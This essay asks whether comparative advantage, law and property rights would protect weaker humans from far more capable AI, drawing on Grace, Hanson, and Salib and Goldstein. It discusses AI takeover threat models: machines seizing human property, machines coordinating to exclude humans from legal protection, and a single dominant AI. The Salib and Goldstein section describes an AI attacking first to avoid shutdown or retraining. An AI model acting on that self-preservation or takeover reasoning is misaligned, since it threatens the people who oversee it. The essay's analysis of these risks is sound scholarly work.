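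### Does comparative advantage protect the weak?

Some people expect trade to protect us even from machines that are better than us at everything. They rely on the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade if they differ in what they have to give up to produce something, which is called comparative advantage.

Suppose a machine can make 100 tools or grow 100 sacks of grain in a day, and it burns the grain as fuel. Marta, a farmer, can make one tool or grow five sacks. For each sack grown, the machine gives up one tool, while Marta gives up only a fifth of a tool. If she grows grain and sells it for half a tool per sack, she ends the day with 2.5 tools instead of the one she could have made. The machine gives Marta 2.5 tools for grain that it could have grown only by making five fewer tools. Both are better off, although the machine is 100 times as good at making tools and 20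 times as good at growing grain.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that comparative advantage means both sides benefit from trade but does not determine how they divide the benefit, so it does not determine how much Marta earns. She will not accept a deal that leaves her worse off than working alone, but she can work alone only because she has a field. A labourer who owns no land or tools lacks this protection, and his wage could fall below what he needs to buy food.

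*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares human workers competing with AGI to horses. The world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has about 90% fewer. Perhaps a horse always had a comparative advantage over a tractor at some task, but that task would not necessarily have earned enough to feed the horse. The essay suggests that people may need another source of income, such as a state benefit or a share of the profits from AI. Both require someone to ensure that the people who control the AI, or the AI itself, keep paying.

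Marta's field may also be worth more to the machine than her work. Suppose it could cover the field with solar panels worth 50 tools a day, while she could still make one tool a day without the field:

| What the machine does | Machine's daily gain, in tools | Marta's daily income, in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 1 |
| Buys her grain | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rents her field for 20 | 30 | 21 |
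| Seizes her field at a cost of 10 | 40 | 1 at most |

The panels benefit Marta greatly if her property is secure, because the machine would pay up to 47.5 tools a day in rent rather than go on buying her grain. But if the machine can take the field by force, she cannot charge more than the 10 tools it would spend doing so. As taking the field gets easier for the machine, the most she can charge falls towards zero. Comparative advantage still holds, but her income depends on who would stop the machine from taking her field.

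*Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that the theorem of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee the weaker side's safety, because it assumes each side can choose to be left alone. The theorem shows that both sides can do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other. It doesn't rule out the stronger side doing even better by killing the weaker and taking its property. For example, Europeans bought furs from Native Americans for generations and still took their land.

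### Why we do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a very powerful AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects away from crops, or look for smoke inside walls. We can't force them to do most of this work.

She also estimates what ants would charge. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so she guesses that a colony might work for $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could carry off about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in America costs about $35 an hour.

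We cannot trade with ants because we cannot tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and an ant may not be able to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. AI systems can communicate with us, so Grace thinks the comparison between ants and us fails. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of a machine's way, which might be easier for the machine than removing them. But she accepts that AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. We might then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk.

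Being able to talk makes a bargain possible, but the weaker side may get a bad deal. Suppose we could promise the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden if they left. They would be better off than if we poisoned them, and we would save the cost of the poison. If we later wanted to pave the garden, our next offer would only have to be slightly better for them than death. Like Marta, the ants could get no more from us than we would lose by doing without their agreement.

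### The case for law

Robin Hanson defends his preference for law over shared values by asking what people would look for if they had to move to another country. They would want work that paid well, cheap goods and protection from thieves. Few would choose a country because its people were sickly or stupid, or would check how its citizens answered a survey about values. He thinks that once machines are vastly more capable than we are, we will be like someone choosing a country to retire to. We will have few skills to sell, but we could live comfortably on our savings if the machines respect our property.

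In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his reply to David Chalmers, Hanson says every reason he can find to fear machines also applies to foreigners. People evolved to fear strangers because they once knew how to keep the peace only with people like themselves. They may also fear that machines will leave their descendants too poor to survive, just as cars left most horses unable to earn their keep. Hanson answers that modest savings and secure property rights could support many of those descendants. War and theft are more serious dangers, but he thinks we have reduced them mainly by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another, not by caring more about distant people.

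Savings are a good answer to the problem of the horses. A horse that owned shares in a car company would have done very well, provided that people respected its ownership. But humans living on savings among machines might lack the protections that pensioners have. Pensioners vote, many have children among the workers, and the workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas machines would not expect to become human.

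Grace adds that it is easier to check whether an agent obeys a law than whether it has good values. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, but could hardly show that its break policy was the best one by some agreed set of values. The builders of an AI can try to give it human values, but everyone else has to trust the builders' honesty and skill.

### When would the strong keep a law that protects the weak?

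Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from much more powerful machines, but partly changed her mind. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. Even a weak victim can then rely on the strength of the rest of the group.

She gives two reasons why such a law might last, neither of which depends on human kindness. The first is that conspirators must win over a majority of the powerful to overthrow it before anyone informs on them. Each new recruit makes them easier to detect, and even listening to their offer is risky. The second is that a successful robbery sets a precedent, so the robbers may later be robbed themselves.

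The law is more likely to protect humans if we own little. Suppose that we own 2% of the world's wealth and that each of ten equally powerful groups of machines owns 9.8%. If the machines rob us and share the proceeds equally, each group will own 10%. Leaving aside any profit from later robberies, a group would do better to protect us if robbing us gave it more than a 2% chance of losing everything in the next round of robbery. If we owned half the world's wealth, each group would double its share by robbing us, so the risk would have to be more than 50% for protecting us to be the better choice.

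Human societies may also keep their laws because people are compassionate or like to conform. Nobody plots to rob the left-handed, but most people would not want to even if the law allowed it. Grace thinks it is more informative to look at groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that the law protects them imperfectly but much better than nothing, though she says she has not studied the question closely.

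The number of machines that hold power matters. If three machines were together stronger than everyone else, they could plan a takeover with little risk that anyone would reveal it, but a million machines would find it much harder to keep such a plan secret. Even if all the machines were far stronger than us, they might still uphold laws that protected us as well as each other, if there were enough of them and none was dominant.

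Grace worries most about an obvious dividing line between humans and machines. If all the machines saw humans as a separate class, they might treat robbing us as a special case. None of the ten groups would then think it was likely to be next, and a 2% risk might fall to almost nothing. Each machine would also expect the others to take its side. She therefore thinks people would be safer among many different kinds of machine, including combinations of human and machine, than beside a single kind with its own laws. This supports Hanson's advice to mix humans and machines under the same institutions.

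History gives some support to this worry. The US Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and the government then drove tens of thousands of Native Americans from their land. White farmers did not lose their farms as a result. Hume's remark about women suggests that living together can help the weaker party, because men find it hard to unite against their wives and daughters. But it helped slowly. In Britain, a woman's movable property generally still passed to her husband when she married for more than a century after Hume wrote.

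The Removal Act also shows why law may fail even without a conspiracy. The powerful can change the law together, and they can do it openly because proposing a bill is legal. Grace would count a statute that let people rob a minority as a breach of the law, because it abandons the commitment to protect anyone under attack. This is consistent with her definition of law, but the victims could not rely on that definition in court.

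Hanson hopes that machines will need property law to deal with one another and will not want to weaken it by robbing us. But they might be able to rob us without weakening it much, by adding a single exception for human property.

### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look at an earlier stage, when humans are still strong enough to decide what machines may own. They consider an AI whose goals conflict with ours. It can expect people to shut it down or retrain it if they find out, so it has a reason to attack first. People can work this out, which gives them a reason to shut it down before it attacks. Both sides would prefer peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it, as in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

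Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, and each side would have a reason to keep one deal so that it could make the next. An AI that attacked us would lose its trading partners and its wealth. These rights lower the earlier threshold by raising the reward for honesty. If punishment still leaves the AI with 2.9 but trade raises its payoff from mutual honesty from 3 to 4, the required chance of meeting again falls from about 0.95 to (5 − 4) / (5 − 2.9), or about 0.48.

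The proposal does not require the AI to care about people, because even a purely selfish one would have something to lose. But an AI that can own property can also buy computers, hire people and gain influence. It might keep every contract until it no longer needed us. The side growing stronger in Fearon's example had the same problem. The rights would also protect machines from humans without ensuring that machines later respected our rights.

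A defender can reply that the present arrangement is no safer, since an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose by attacking. If AIs came to hold most of their wealth under the same law as ours, many of them might have reason to defend that law against any AI that tried to overthrow it. That would resemble the situation Grace describes, and it would have the same weakness if the AIs could agree to exclude us.

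None of these arrangements would restrain a single machine more powerful than everyone else combined. It would not need to recruit conspirators, fear a precedent or amend a law. Grace accepts that if one AI were likely to gain such control almost at once, we should probably concentrate on its values. Like Hume's creatures, we would keep our property only as long as the machine wanted us to. But the machine might not need to share most of our values. If it mainly wanted paperclips but also cared a little about keeping its promises, or about us, it might leave us the Earth, because it would have the rest of the galaxy.
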